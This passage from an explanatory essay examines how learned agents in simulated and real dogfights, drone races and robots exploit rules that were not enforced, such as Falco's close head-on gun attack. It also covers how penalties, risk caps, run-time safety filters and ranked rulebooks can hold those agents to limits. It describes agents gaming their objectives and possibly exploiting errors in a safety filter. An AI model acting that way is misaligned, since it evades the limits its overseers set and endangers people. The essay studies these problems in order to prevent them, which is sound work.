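The result suggests a reply to the objection about incumbents. A rule has a claim to be part of the task if it serves the purpose of the activity, and a win that defeats this purpose is a failure even if the rule is vaguely worded. Racing is meant to show who drives best, and pushing rivals off the track or weaving in front of them makes the outcome depend on something else. The rules against such driving also protect people from injury. That reason doesn't apply in a video game, but the rules still serve the purpose of racing there.

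A rule that served only to keep the leaders in front would have no such claim. Breaking it would still violate the rules of that contest, but a win gained that way would be a reason to change them. Eurisko's fleets, by contrast, were legal, so the organisers could not fairly say that it had cheated in 1981, though they could fairly change the rules for the following year.

The third view fits the dogfights of 2020 poorly for a similar reason. The Air Force's limits on distance and angle exist to keep practice flights safe, and the trials did not enforce them, so Heron's agent did not fail at the task DARPA set. But if the Air Force put the same policy in a real jet as a training partner, keeping those limits would be part of the task, and the policy could fail at it on the first pass.

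## Does the advantage survive on real aircraft and robots?

A tactic that wins in a simulator can fail on a real machine for two reasons. The machine may be unable to perform it, because real air, motors and sensors behave differently from simulated ones. Or the tactic may work but have a consequence the simulator left out, such as a collision. Engineers call the difference between a simulator and the physical world the simulation gap. Several groups have now flown learned policies on full-size fighters and small racing drones. The drone teams have published detailed results, but the US military has released very little about its dogfights.

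### From simulated to real F-16s

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to fly like other aircraft. In December 2022, AI agents flew it against simulated opponents for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the agents came from APL and three companies: EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI. Shield AI had bought Falco's developer, Heron Systems, in 2021. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said that the team had no major problems but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he did not specify.

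In September 2023 the X-62A, flown by AI, faced a real F-16 with a human pilot. The AI first defended, then attacked, and finally the two aircraft flew at each other nose to nose. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This was presumably their combined speed, since F-16s dogfight much more slowly. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights. Separate software guarded against collisions and unsafe manoeuvres.

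These passes sound like Falco's attack, but they were much milder. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent. Under the scoring of the 2020 contest, an aircraft that approached at 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second), aimed perfectly and broke off at 2,000 feet would do

D = (3000 − 2000)² / (2 × 2500 × 1760) ≈ 0.11

of damage. It would need nine such passes to destroy an opponent.

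The AI may not have been allowed to shoot on these passes. In a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024), a member of the programme said there were "no violations of the training rules" during the campaign. Those rules require a head-on gun attack to end well before a gun like Falco's comes into range. If the AI obeyed them, it passed its opponent head-on without using Falco's tactic.

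### What the figure of 21 flights counts

The 21 test flights mentioned in many accounts of these dogfights were the programme's flights in three test periods between December 2022 and September 2023, according to The War Zone. Most of that time went into preparation, during which the developers changed more than 100,000 lines of software. Niles, in *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, gives the figure of 21 directly after describing the passes against the crewed F-16, so a reader could easily take it for the number of dogfights.

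Accounts differ on whether the 21 flights include those against the crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights began. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, also reported 12 AI flights in the first half of December 2022, but some of these belonged to a separate programme on long-range combat. None of these accounts gives the number of dogfights against the crewed aircraft.

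### The limits added before flight

Hefron told reporters that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The developers added such limits before the live dogfights.

An agent could gain a good deal from this omission. In a level turn at speed v, an aircraft pulling n times the force of gravity flies a circle of radius

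r = v² / (g√(n² − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At the same speed, a 12 g turn has a radius about a quarter smaller than a 9 g turn. An agent that ignored the strain on its wings could therefore turn inside a pilot who respected it. The actual gain may have been small, because an F-16's flight computer normally holds turns to about 9 g anyway.

Comparing the AI's win rate before and after the developers added the limits would show whether its advantage survives them, but no such comparison is public. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* describes later flights in which an agent manoeuvred hard enough to dodge simulated missiles while staying within the aircraft's structural and handling limits. However, dodging a missile is a different task from beating a pilot.

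### Who won the real dogfights

Hefron declined to say who won in September 2023 because the result is classified. The closest thing to a public result came in May 2024, when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A against an F-16 pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience. They tried about a dozen situations with three versions of the AI. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024), he called it "roughly an even fight" and said the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot.

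Banger had a similar number of flying hours when he lost 5–0 to Falco, so the advantage may have shrunk once the AI had to fly a real aircraft under real rules. But Kendall gave an impression, not a score, and he strongly supported the technology. Unlike the 2020 fights, those he watched allowed for short-range missiles as well as guns, and they used different agents. A month earlier, Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, had told The War Zone that his company's AI pilot won 99.9% of its engagements. That figure must come almost entirely from simulation, because there had been few real fights.

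The AI also kept one advantage from the simulator. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Air Force test pilot Search (2025) explains that the X-62A received its opponent's data directly instead of detecting the opponent with its own sensors, and that it had not faced uncooperative adversaries. An AI that fights evenly under these conditions might lose to an enemy that is hard to detect.

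No public result shows whether Falco's head-on gun attack still wins under flight rules. The published flights do show that an agent can control a real fighter close to another aircraft without breaking those rules.

### The move to longer range

More recent flights have dealt with the sensor problem. In April 2026 an agent built by Lockheed Martin flew the X-62A using a pod that detects other aircraft by their heat. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in August that the agent had made 27 successful intercepts of a live target over eight flights. However, an intercept requires an aircraft to reach its target, but not to outfight it.

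The Air Force has also converted several ordinary F-16s for AI control under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown one in Florida. According to Aerospace America, a test pilot took off, handed control to the AI and took control back for the landing. The programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, told the magazine that agents would now fly under "exactly the same conditions" as human pilots in training. If those conditions include the training rules, the agents will not be allowed to use the head-on gun attack here either.

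DARPA's next goal is combat between groups of aircraft too far apart to see each other. Mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters had become routine by autumn 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (2026). Sweden's Gripen E fighter is already flying with AI agents in long-range combat trials, as Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reported. Fighters use missiles at such distances, so these trials are unlikely to show whether Falco's gun attack works.

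### Swift against three champions

A racing drone can crash without killing anyone, so its developers can test the risks of aggressive flying directly. In 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift raced three human champions on a real indoor track. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The human pilots steered by live video from their drones and had a week to practise.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) dealt with the gap between simulation and real flight by using flight data to improve their simulator. They first trained a policy for their drone system, Swift, in simulation, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. Then they flew the drone around the real track while external cameras recorded its exact position. The recordings showed where the simulator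 had mispredicted the drone's motion and where the drone had misjudged its own position. The team added the errors in motion to the simulator as corrections, because they were mostly predictable, and the errors in judging position as noise, because they were more random. They then trained the policy further in the improved simulator. The method worked well for this drone on this track, but a change in lighting could still have caused Swift to fail.

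Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. It gained much of its time in tight turns, such as the split-S, a diving half-loop through two gates. The human pilots were faster at the start and end of this manoeuvre but slower overall. They also turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people are used to keeping the next gate in view, whereas Swift had learned to do without it for part of some turns. This is a modest example of an agent gaining an advantage on a real machine by dropping an expert habit.

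Only two of Swift's ten losses came from being slower than the human. It lost four races by hitting a gate and four by colliding with its opponent. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, so it took the same risks near the gates whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

Collisions with opponents decided four of the 25 races, or 16%. The 2020 dogfights left out this kind of harm. Swift still won most of its races, so it kept its advantage. But a drone race is a low-stakes test, because the worst a collision can do is lose the race and destroy the drone.

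### The races of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 MonoRace, a drone racing system from Delft University of Technology, won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, beating three human world champions. It used a single camera and motion sensors, with no external tracking even during preparation. The organisers supplied the drone and designed the 11-gate track.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) gives the official times. The Delft drone finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither human opponent recorded a time. In the final, neither the drone nor the human recorded a time. The best human time in the rest of the tournament was 19.14 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster when it finished. But no champion completed the course against it, and three heats are too few to show how often it would win.

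The Delft team trained six policies and named each after its fastest time on the track, so M16 was the quickest and M23 the slowest. The faster policies were less reliable. M23 completed 88% of its 43 flights, while M17 completed five of seven. If these rates hold against an opponent that always finishes in 30 seconds, M23 wins about 88% of races and M17 about 71%, so M23 is the better choice. If the opponent always finishes in 20 seconds, M23 always loses and M17 still wins about 71%. The right amount of risk therefore depends on the opponent, and human pilots adjust for this during a race.

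The team's simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but its simulated crash rates were much less reliable because the simulator did not accurately model the drone's errors in judging its position from camera images. In terms of the earlier inequality ΔV > qL, such a simulator can give a good estimate of how much a tactic gains (ΔV) but a bad estimate of how often it ends in an accident (q).

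A human won the following season. In January 2026 the South Korean champion Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), the institute's own report, describes how Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew cleanly behind it. The drone crashed only occasionally, but it could not recover when it did. In the deciding race it clipped a gate and was out. Kim had recovered from a fall of his own, and a researcher on the losing team said this ability to recover was the difference between them.

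News of the Delft win circulated again in October 2026, 18 months after the race, for example in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026). By then, a human had won the next race.

Autonomous drones have had more trouble when several fly together. The Delft drone could not detect other drones. This caused no problems in its races against humans. But in a race between four autonomous drones, it lapped the slower ones, flew into one of them and came third. In a similar race in January 2026, only one of the four drones completed the course.

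### Turns too hard for the sensors

MonoRace also shows that a learned motion can exceed what the hardware can handle. The policy could accelerate the drone at up to 7 g. With vibration and noise added, the total sometimes passed 16 g, the most the drone's accelerometer could measure. Beyond that point, the readings could be badly wrong. The drone then lost track of its position and crashed, most often in the split-S.

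The team changed the software that estimated the drone's position rather than restricting the policy to gentler turns. When the accelerometer's readings disagreed too much with a mathematical model of the drone, the new software used the model's prediction and relied more on the camera. M17 had crashed in two of four flights before this change and completed all three flights after it. The sample is tiny, but Bahnam and colleagues traced both crashes to the accelerometer, so the change probably helped.

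Hard acceleration also bent the long camera cables, which then touched other parts and picked up interference. In ten recorded flights, between 8% and 75% of the images were corrupted, and two flights ended in crashes. Here too, the team fixed the equipment and kept flying fast.

The 16 g figure was the range of a sensor, not a safety limit, so the Delft case doesn't show how much speed the policy would have lost if it had been forced to stay below 16 g. The X-62A's developers did impose a limit to protect the aircraft, but its effect on the AI's results is secret. Neither case involved protecting bystanders, where engineers would have less freedom to adapt the equipment to the policy.

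### Which tactics survived

The table compares the tactics discussed so far in this section.

| Tactic | Tested on a real machine? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turning tightly with the next gate out of view for longer | Yes, by Swift | Gained time |
| Flying at full speed whether ahead or behind | Yes, by Swift | Fastest race, but four losses from hitting gates |
| Flying as if no other drone were there | Yes, by Swift and MonoRace | Won most races against humans, but caused collisions |
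| Turning too hard for the accelerometer | Yes, by MonoRace | Caused crashes until the team changed the software |
| Overloading the airframe | No, the developers added limits first | Effect on the win rate not public |
| Attacking head-on with guns at close range | No public test | Unknown |

None of these tactics disappeared because it failed in the physical world. The drone tactics worked at least some of the time, even counting crashes, and their developers kept them. The airframe limits ruled out overloading before the dogfights began, and the training rules probably did the same for the head-on attack. GT Sophy kept winning after its developers made it race more fairly, but that was in a video game.

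Testing the head-on attack properly would take far more flying than testing a drone. In the earlier example, the attack was worth using in practice fights only if it caused fewer than one collision in 20,000 attempts. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would need about 60,000 passes without a collision. At a dozen passes per flight, roughly what Kendall saw, that would take 5,000 flights. Testers also can't assume that collisions are rare. Valpiani pointed out that F-16s and F/A-18s have had dozens of mid-air collisions over the past few decades, even though training rules are meant to keep them apart.

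The combat example allowed one collision in 20 attempts, and about 60 passes without a collision would be enough to support that rate. Five flights with two uncrewed aircraft could provide those passes, and nobody would die if the tactic is as dangerous as pilots think. Any further passes could be run in a simulator, but only if it predicts crashes better than the Delft team's did.

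## Can the rule be written into training or enforced in operation?

Nobody has published how much obeying the training rules reduced the X-62A's chances of winning its dogfights, but an invented example shows how large such a reduction can be. Suppose an agent has two ways to fight. Attacking head-on wins 80% of fights and causes a collision in 2%, while pursuing from behind wins 60% and causes a collision in 0.1%. If the reward counts only wins, the agent will always attack head-on.

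A developer who wants to prevent this can penalize collisions during training, cap their frequency during training, or install a filter that corrects the agent's commands during operation. These methods produce different behaviour even when they are meant to enforce the same rule.

### A price on collisions

Let a win be worth 1 and a collision cost L wins. On average, the head-on attack earns 0.80 − 0.02L per fight and pursuit earns 0.60 − 0.001L. Pursuit is better if

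0.019L > 0.20,

so the head-on attack stops paying once a collision costs more than about 10.5 wins.

The right penalty for a collision depends on whether the flight is practice or combat and whether the aircraft has a pilot. In the earlier example, the penalty equaled the value of 10,000 practice wins or 10 combat wins. Suppose also that it equals 3 combat wins if the aircraft has no pilot.

| Situation | Cost of a collision, in wins | Head-on attack earns | Pursuit earns | Best choice |
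|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat, uncrewed | 3 | 0.74 | 0.597 | Head-on |
| Combat, crewed | 10 | 0.60 | 0.59 | Head-on, barely |
| Practice, crewed | 10,000 | −199.2 | −9.4 | Avoid the fight |

In crewed combat, raising the estimated value of a pilot and aircraft from 10 wins to 11 turns an agent that always attacks head-on into one that never does. Few people could say confidently which figure is right. In practice fights, the penalty for a collision exceeds 600 wins, so even pursuit loses points. An agent with that penalty would score best by staying away from its opponent, much as one version of GT Sophy pulled over to let the other cars pass. Air forces still hold practice fights because pilots learn from them, but this reward function gives no points for learning.

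Removing the pilot makes a collision less serious only if the other aircraft is uncrewed or belongs to an enemy. An uncrewed training partner that hits a crewed jet can still kill someone.

A penalty sets how many wins offset one collision, but an organisation is more likely to have a maximum risk in mind. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are therefore a poor default for non-negotiable requirements. They give a small example in which no penalty works. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x within some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals the limit. If the penalty per unit of sin x is less than 1, the best choice is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If it is more than 1, the best choice is x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible.

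The dogfight has the same problem. Suppose the Air Force would accept collisions in 0.5% of fights. Penalizing a collision by less than 10.5 wins produces a rate of 2%, and penalizing it by more produces 0.1%. At exactly 10.5 wins, both rates score the same, so the penalty does not push the agent toward 0.5%.

Where intermediate results are possible, developers usually have to find the right penalty by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to lose at least half its connections. Finding a suitable penalty took seven complete training runs, while a method that used the limit directly took one. They add that a developer can pass off a lower penalty as routine tuning, whereas anyone can see when an organisation relaxes a stated limit.

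A developer can penalise the forbidden attack instead of the collision. Even with no penalty for collisions, a penalty of more than 0.2 wins per head-on attack makes pursuit the better choice. The penalty can be this small because it applies to every head-on attack, not just the one in fifty that ends in a collision, and this should also make it easier for the agent to learn the rule. However, the program then has to recognise every breach. Distance and angle are easy to measure in a simulator, but blame for a collision is hard to determine, and GT Sophy found the cases that its developers' rules missed.

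### A cap on risk

The usual way to state a limit is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c to the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, together with a cap d on the expected total cost. The agent should make its expected total reward, J(π), as large as possible while keeping

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

In the dogfight, let the cost be 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. Without discounting, C is then the chance of a collision in one fight. Suppose the cap is 0.5%, and the agent attacks head-on in a fraction p of its fights. It reaches the cap when

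0.02p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.005,

which gives p = 4/19, or about 21%. The agent then wins 0.60 + 0.20p of its fights, or about 64%. It has no reason to attack head-on less often, because unused risk earns nothing. A budget for collisions is therefore not a prohibition on the tactic that causes them. A capable agent would not choose its 21% at random, either. It would save the attack for the fights in which it gained the most for the risk.

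Training programs often enforce a cap with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty that adjusts itself. The agent maximises J − λ(C − d), so λ acts as the price of a collision. After each round of training, the program updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η sets the size of the steps. If collisions exceed the cap, the price rises, and if they fall below it, the price drops.

Suppose η is 100 and the price starts at zero. The agent attacks head-on, so the price rises by 100 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 1.5 per round. After eight rounds it reaches 12, which is above the break-even price of 10.5, so the agent switches to pursuit. The price then falls by 100 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.4 per round, and after four rounds it is low enough for the agent to switch back. In the long run, the agent attacks head-on in about 21% of rounds, which keeps its average risk within the cap. But a developer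 who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a policy that always attacks head-on and has four times the permitted risk. A neural network changes more gradually than this, and developers can damp the updates, but the problem remains. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a multiplier method and another well-known constrained method on simulated robots. Both exceeded their limits during training and even after their policies had settled.

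The cap also applies only to the opponents used in training. The 2% risk of the head-on attack depends on how often the other aircraft turns away. The same policy could collide far more often against an opponent that never turns away, and training would not have revealed this.

A developer who wants a real prohibition can lower the cap to 0.1%, which rules out head-on attacks, but any lower cap also rules out pursuit. It is usually better to count breaches instead of collisions. If every gun attack that continues past the angle limit counts as one breach and the cap is zero, the agent is never allowed to make such an attack, even when it would have been safe.

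### Constraints on walking robots

Most of the recent evidence that constraints work on real machines comes from legged robots, where the limits protect motors and joints. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reviews this work. Limits in physical units were easier to understand and adjust than penalty weights. But multiplier methods need a separate estimate of future cost for each limit, and training becomes less stable as the number of limits grows.

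A newer method avoids these estimates by sometimes ending a training run when the robot breaks a limit, so the robot loses the reward it could still have earned. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) used it on a two-legged robot called Bolt, with caps on how often the robot may exceed each limit, regardless of how far it exceeds it.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. It sets strict limits on the robot's arms, which should stay steady, and loose ones on its legs, which have to react to the ground. This version also gives the robot some chance of losing its future reward once it reaches 70% of a limit. In simulation, a policy with only a simple penalty for jerky movement broke the various limits in 5% to 8% of time steps,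 compared with 0.10% to 0.16% for the constrained policy.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the constraints, because a more carefully designed penalty brought the figures down to between 0.15% and 0.31%. The difference was clearer on the real robot. The constrained policy's arm commands changed less than half as sharply as those of the policy trained with the better penalty. With a 1.2 kg weight in its hand, the robot completed every run under the constrained policy, but an operator had to step in to keep it stable under the other policy.

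A stricter setting reduced violations to 0.05% or less but increased the error in following the commanded speed from 0.30 to 0.35 metres per second. Panchal and colleagues chose the limits by hand and acknowledge that other hardware may need different ones.

Ending the run works as a punishment for a walking robot because the robot loses the reward it would have earned over the rest of a long run. It would work badly for collisions in the dogfight. An agent that collides loses at most the win it was about to get, but the penalty has to equal 10.5 wins before the agent gives up the head-on attack. Ending the fight as soon as the agent breaks the angle limit would work much better, because the agent could then never win by breaking it.

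### A filter between the agent and the controls

A run-time filter checks each command before the aircraft carries it out, without changing the reward function. Its main advantage is that engineers can examine the filter without understanding the neural network that issues the commands. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, note that proving an autonomous controller safe by ordinary testing might take hundreds of billions of hours.

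Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a number h that depends on the situation and is zero or more as long as the aircraft is safe. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition. From every safe state, the aircraft must have some command that keeps the rate of change of h above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The filter then picks the command closest to the agent's own that satisfies

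dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

When the aircraft is far from danger, h is large and the agent can act freely. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it is allowed to decrease also approaches zero, so an aircraft that starts safe remains safe.

For the 500-foot rule, let r be the distance between the aircraft in feet, h = r − 500, and α(h) = 0.5h, with a rate of 0.5 per second. The filter permits the earlier head-on closing speed of 1,520 feet per second only while

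0.5(r − 500) ≥ 1520,

or r ≥ 3,540 feet. The gun in the 2020 contest reached only 3,000 feet, so the filter acts before the agent can do any damage.

The agent cannot preserve its head-on shot by slowing down. At 3,000 feet, the filter allows a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second. The opponent contributes 760 of that, leaving 490 for the agent's aircraft. If the agent kept its speed, it would have to point about 50 degrees away from the opponent, which would put the opponent far outside the gun's narrow cone. To keep its aim, it would have to brake at about 21 g. The filter therefore eliminates the head-on attack, and the agent's best remaining option is pursuit, which wins 60% of its fights, compared with 64% under the budget.

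The calculation shows that the filter would stop the attack, but not that the aircraft could turn as fast as the filter requires. At 9 g and 450 knots, an F-16 turns about 22 degrees per second, so it cannot turn 50 degrees in the 0.4 seconds it takes to get from 3,540 feet to 3,000. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier function for this aircraft. A real filter has to calculate when to start the turn from what the aircraft can do, and it cannot guarantee the distance by counting on the opponent to turn away. If the opponent flies straight on, an instant 9 g turn has to start at about 2,900 feet to keep the two aircraft 500 feet apart. If rolling into the turn takes half a second, it has to start at about 3,600 feet, which is again outside gun range, so enforcing the 500-foot rule alone is enough to rule out the attack.

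The simplest filter that Molnar and colleagues tested could make an aircraft speed up, slow down or pitch, but not roll, which an aircraft must do to turn. When the simulated aircraft approached a geofence, the edge of its permitted airspace, the filter commanded it to stop in mid-air. A barrier function that accounted for rolling made it turn away instead. In a detailed simulation of the X-62A flown by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, this improved filter steered the aircraft clear of another one in its path. This was an easy test, however, because the network had learned only to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, and a close pass would not have increased its reward.

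### The filter on a real F-16

In September 2024, engineers tested a related filter on the real X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter completed all 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits on altitude, g-force and airspace.

The filter dealt with the turning problem by planning an escape. It repeatedly calculated what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a level 180-degree turn. If this turn would stay well within every limit, the pilot kept full control. As the margin shrank, the filter mixed in more of the escape turn:

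command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × escape command,

with w rising smoothly from near 0 to 1 at the edge of safety. Automatic ground collision avoidance works more abruptly. When it predicts a crash, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and inside the geofence, even when the pilot steered hard towards the boundary for about 25 seconds. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the filter limited the command and the aircraft overshot it. A larger margin would fix that. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control alternated between the pilot and the filter, and the filter began to act quite far above the floor.

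These flights are good evidence that a filter can hold a real fighter to written limits while someone is trying to break them. They don't show that it would stop a head-on attack, because Singletary and colleagues left collision avoidance with other aircraft to future work. Avoiding another aircraft is harder than staying inside a geofence, because the other aircraft can manoeuvre. A learned policy would be a tougher test than a pilot, because it could learn to exploit errors in the filter's simplified model of the aircraft.

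### Training with the filter on

If engineers add the filter only after training, the agent will keep starting head-on attacks and the filter will keep turning it away, probably into a poor position. It might then win fewer than 60% of its fights. Training with the filter lets the agent learn pursuit instead. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) reports simulations in which agents trained with a filter outperformed those trained without one on every measure. The only safety violations occurred when an agent started in an unsafe position, where a filter may have no safe command available.

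*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filtered agent can eventually perform as well as the best policy that stays within the same limits. With a perfect filter, the dogfighting agent could still do as well as it would by pursuit, but it would lose the extra 20 percentage points from the head-on attack.

In competition, an opponent can also exploit a filter. Suppose one aircraft has a filter that always turns it away at 3,600 feet, and the other has no filter. The second can fly straight at the first and choose when to make it turn. The first aircraft is in the same position as a robot in the doorway game that must always hold back.

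Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied this problem with two four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long, each trying to reach the other's end first. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Collisions counted against the robot that was approaching the other faster. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with this filter in place. In simulation, with 3,900 trials for each pairing, this method beat eight others, including penalties and expected-cost caps. It also worked on a real robot playing against a person.

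Wu and colleagues proved that with perfect filters, neither player can exploit the other as long as both commit to safe moves. Players in their game have a strong reason to do so, because a reckless player that causes a collision loses. In the 2020 dogfights, flying at the other aircraft carried no such penalty, so a filtered agent would have been at a disadvantage against Falco. It is much more reasonable to assume that both sides will commit to safe moves in practice fights, where both are subject to the same rules.

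### Rules that give way to other rules

A filter needs at least one command that satisfies every limit. An aircraft flying along the edge of its permitted airspace, for example, may have to cross the boundary to stay 500 feet away from another aircraft that turns towards it. Molnar and colleagues can combine several limits into one barrier function, but only if the limits are compatible. The general conditions for this remain an open problem.

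Self-driving cars often face conflicts between rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed ranking the rules. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the function can measure how long the car was speeding, so a car that must break the limit does so as briefly as possible. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranking rule that y violates more than x. When every rule has its own rank, this works like alphabetical order, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same.

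A car that can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line will cross the line, because avoiding collisions ranks higher. The aircraft at the boundary would also leave its airspace, but by as little as possible. Where engineers leave two rules unranked, the planner may favor either one.

Ranking differs from a penalty because no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for breaking a higher rule. If "minimise the risk of collision" ranks above "win", the agent will choose pursuit over a head-on attack even if the risk is 0.100% for pursuit and 0.101% for the attack, and it will avoid the fight altogether if allowed. To prevent this, the higher rule should have a threshold, such as 500 feet of separation, beyond which extra safety no longer counts.

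The order of the rules can also have uncomfortable results. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. At the permitted braking rate, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When collisions that were its own fault counted as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second ranking protects the company from blame but makes the impact harder. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not settle such questions alone, and that the rankings for safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate.

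The company's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. The researchers estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, counting only those they could foresee. The 200 include rare rules, such as not scaring farm animals.

### Rules that nobody thought to write

All of these methods need somebody to turn the rule into a formula. If nobody has thought of a rule, the reward has no penalty for breaking it, the constrained process has no cost, the filter has no h and the rulebook has no entry. The agent is then free to break that rule, as the robot in the opening example was free to break the vase.

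Engineers can search for missing rules systematically. Hobbs and colleagues did so for a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. They first listed the losses they wanted to prevent, such as death or a destroyed aircraft, then six hazards that could lead to them. They also drew a diagram of who controls what. For each command in the diagram, they asked whether it could be unsafe to give the command, withhold it, give it too early or too late, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon. They also used regulations, earlier studies and interviews.

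During this work they found that some rules did not fit the usual form. They called these soft constraints and proposed using them in training without strictly enforcing them. For example, flying quickly through the turbulent wake of the aircraft ahead may be harmless, but staying in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. A hard limit would have to ban every crossing or permit them all.

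A broad rule can also cover dangers its author never considered. A filter that keeps aircraft 500 feet apart prevents many accidents with debris, whether or not its author considered debris. But an agent trained to win may find a tactic the rule permits. It might learn to approach its opponent so that the opponent's own filter steers the opponent out of the permitted airspace, while the two aircraft stay 500 feet apart. Hobbs and colleagues' list of dangerous scenarios includes one aircraft forcing the path of another, but in formation flight neither has a reason to do this. In a contest it could be a winning tactic, and the organisers would probably ban it only after seeing it, as happened with the repair of Eurisko's ships.

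Hobbs and colleagues rely on people to handle conditions outside the plan. The test aircraft would carry a safety pilot who could take over at any time, and both crews would take control and end the test if anything unforeseen happened. This relies on someone in the air or on the ground noticing the problem, which is reasonable for a scripted daylight flight with no opponent. In a dogfight, the safety pilot would have to recognise a dangerous tactic that nobody had described, with perhaps two seconds to act.

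## Can the rule be learned from what people do and how they judge?

Experts follow many rules they have never written down, and some they could not write down. Racing stewards can recognise an unfair push, but Sony AI's developers failed to turn that judgement into a formula. A program might still learn such a rule from what experts avoid doing, or from how they judge what others do.

### Inferring a rule from a detour

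Inverse constraint learning takes a reward function and some demonstrations, and looks for a constraint that explains why the demonstrators earned less reward than they could have. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained in it takes the shorter bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer one, which earns less reward in the simulator. A program that assumes the expert wants the reward can infer that something rules out the shorter bridge, even though it has no information about the lion.

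Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that a demonstrator takes a path ξ with total reward R(ξ) with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the available paths. Such a person usually takes the better path but sometimes a worse one. Economists use closely related formulas to infer people's preferences from their choices, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

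Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 and the only other path is worth 8. Without a rule, the demonstrator takes the worse path with probability

exp(8) / (exp(8) + exp(10)) ≈ 0.12.

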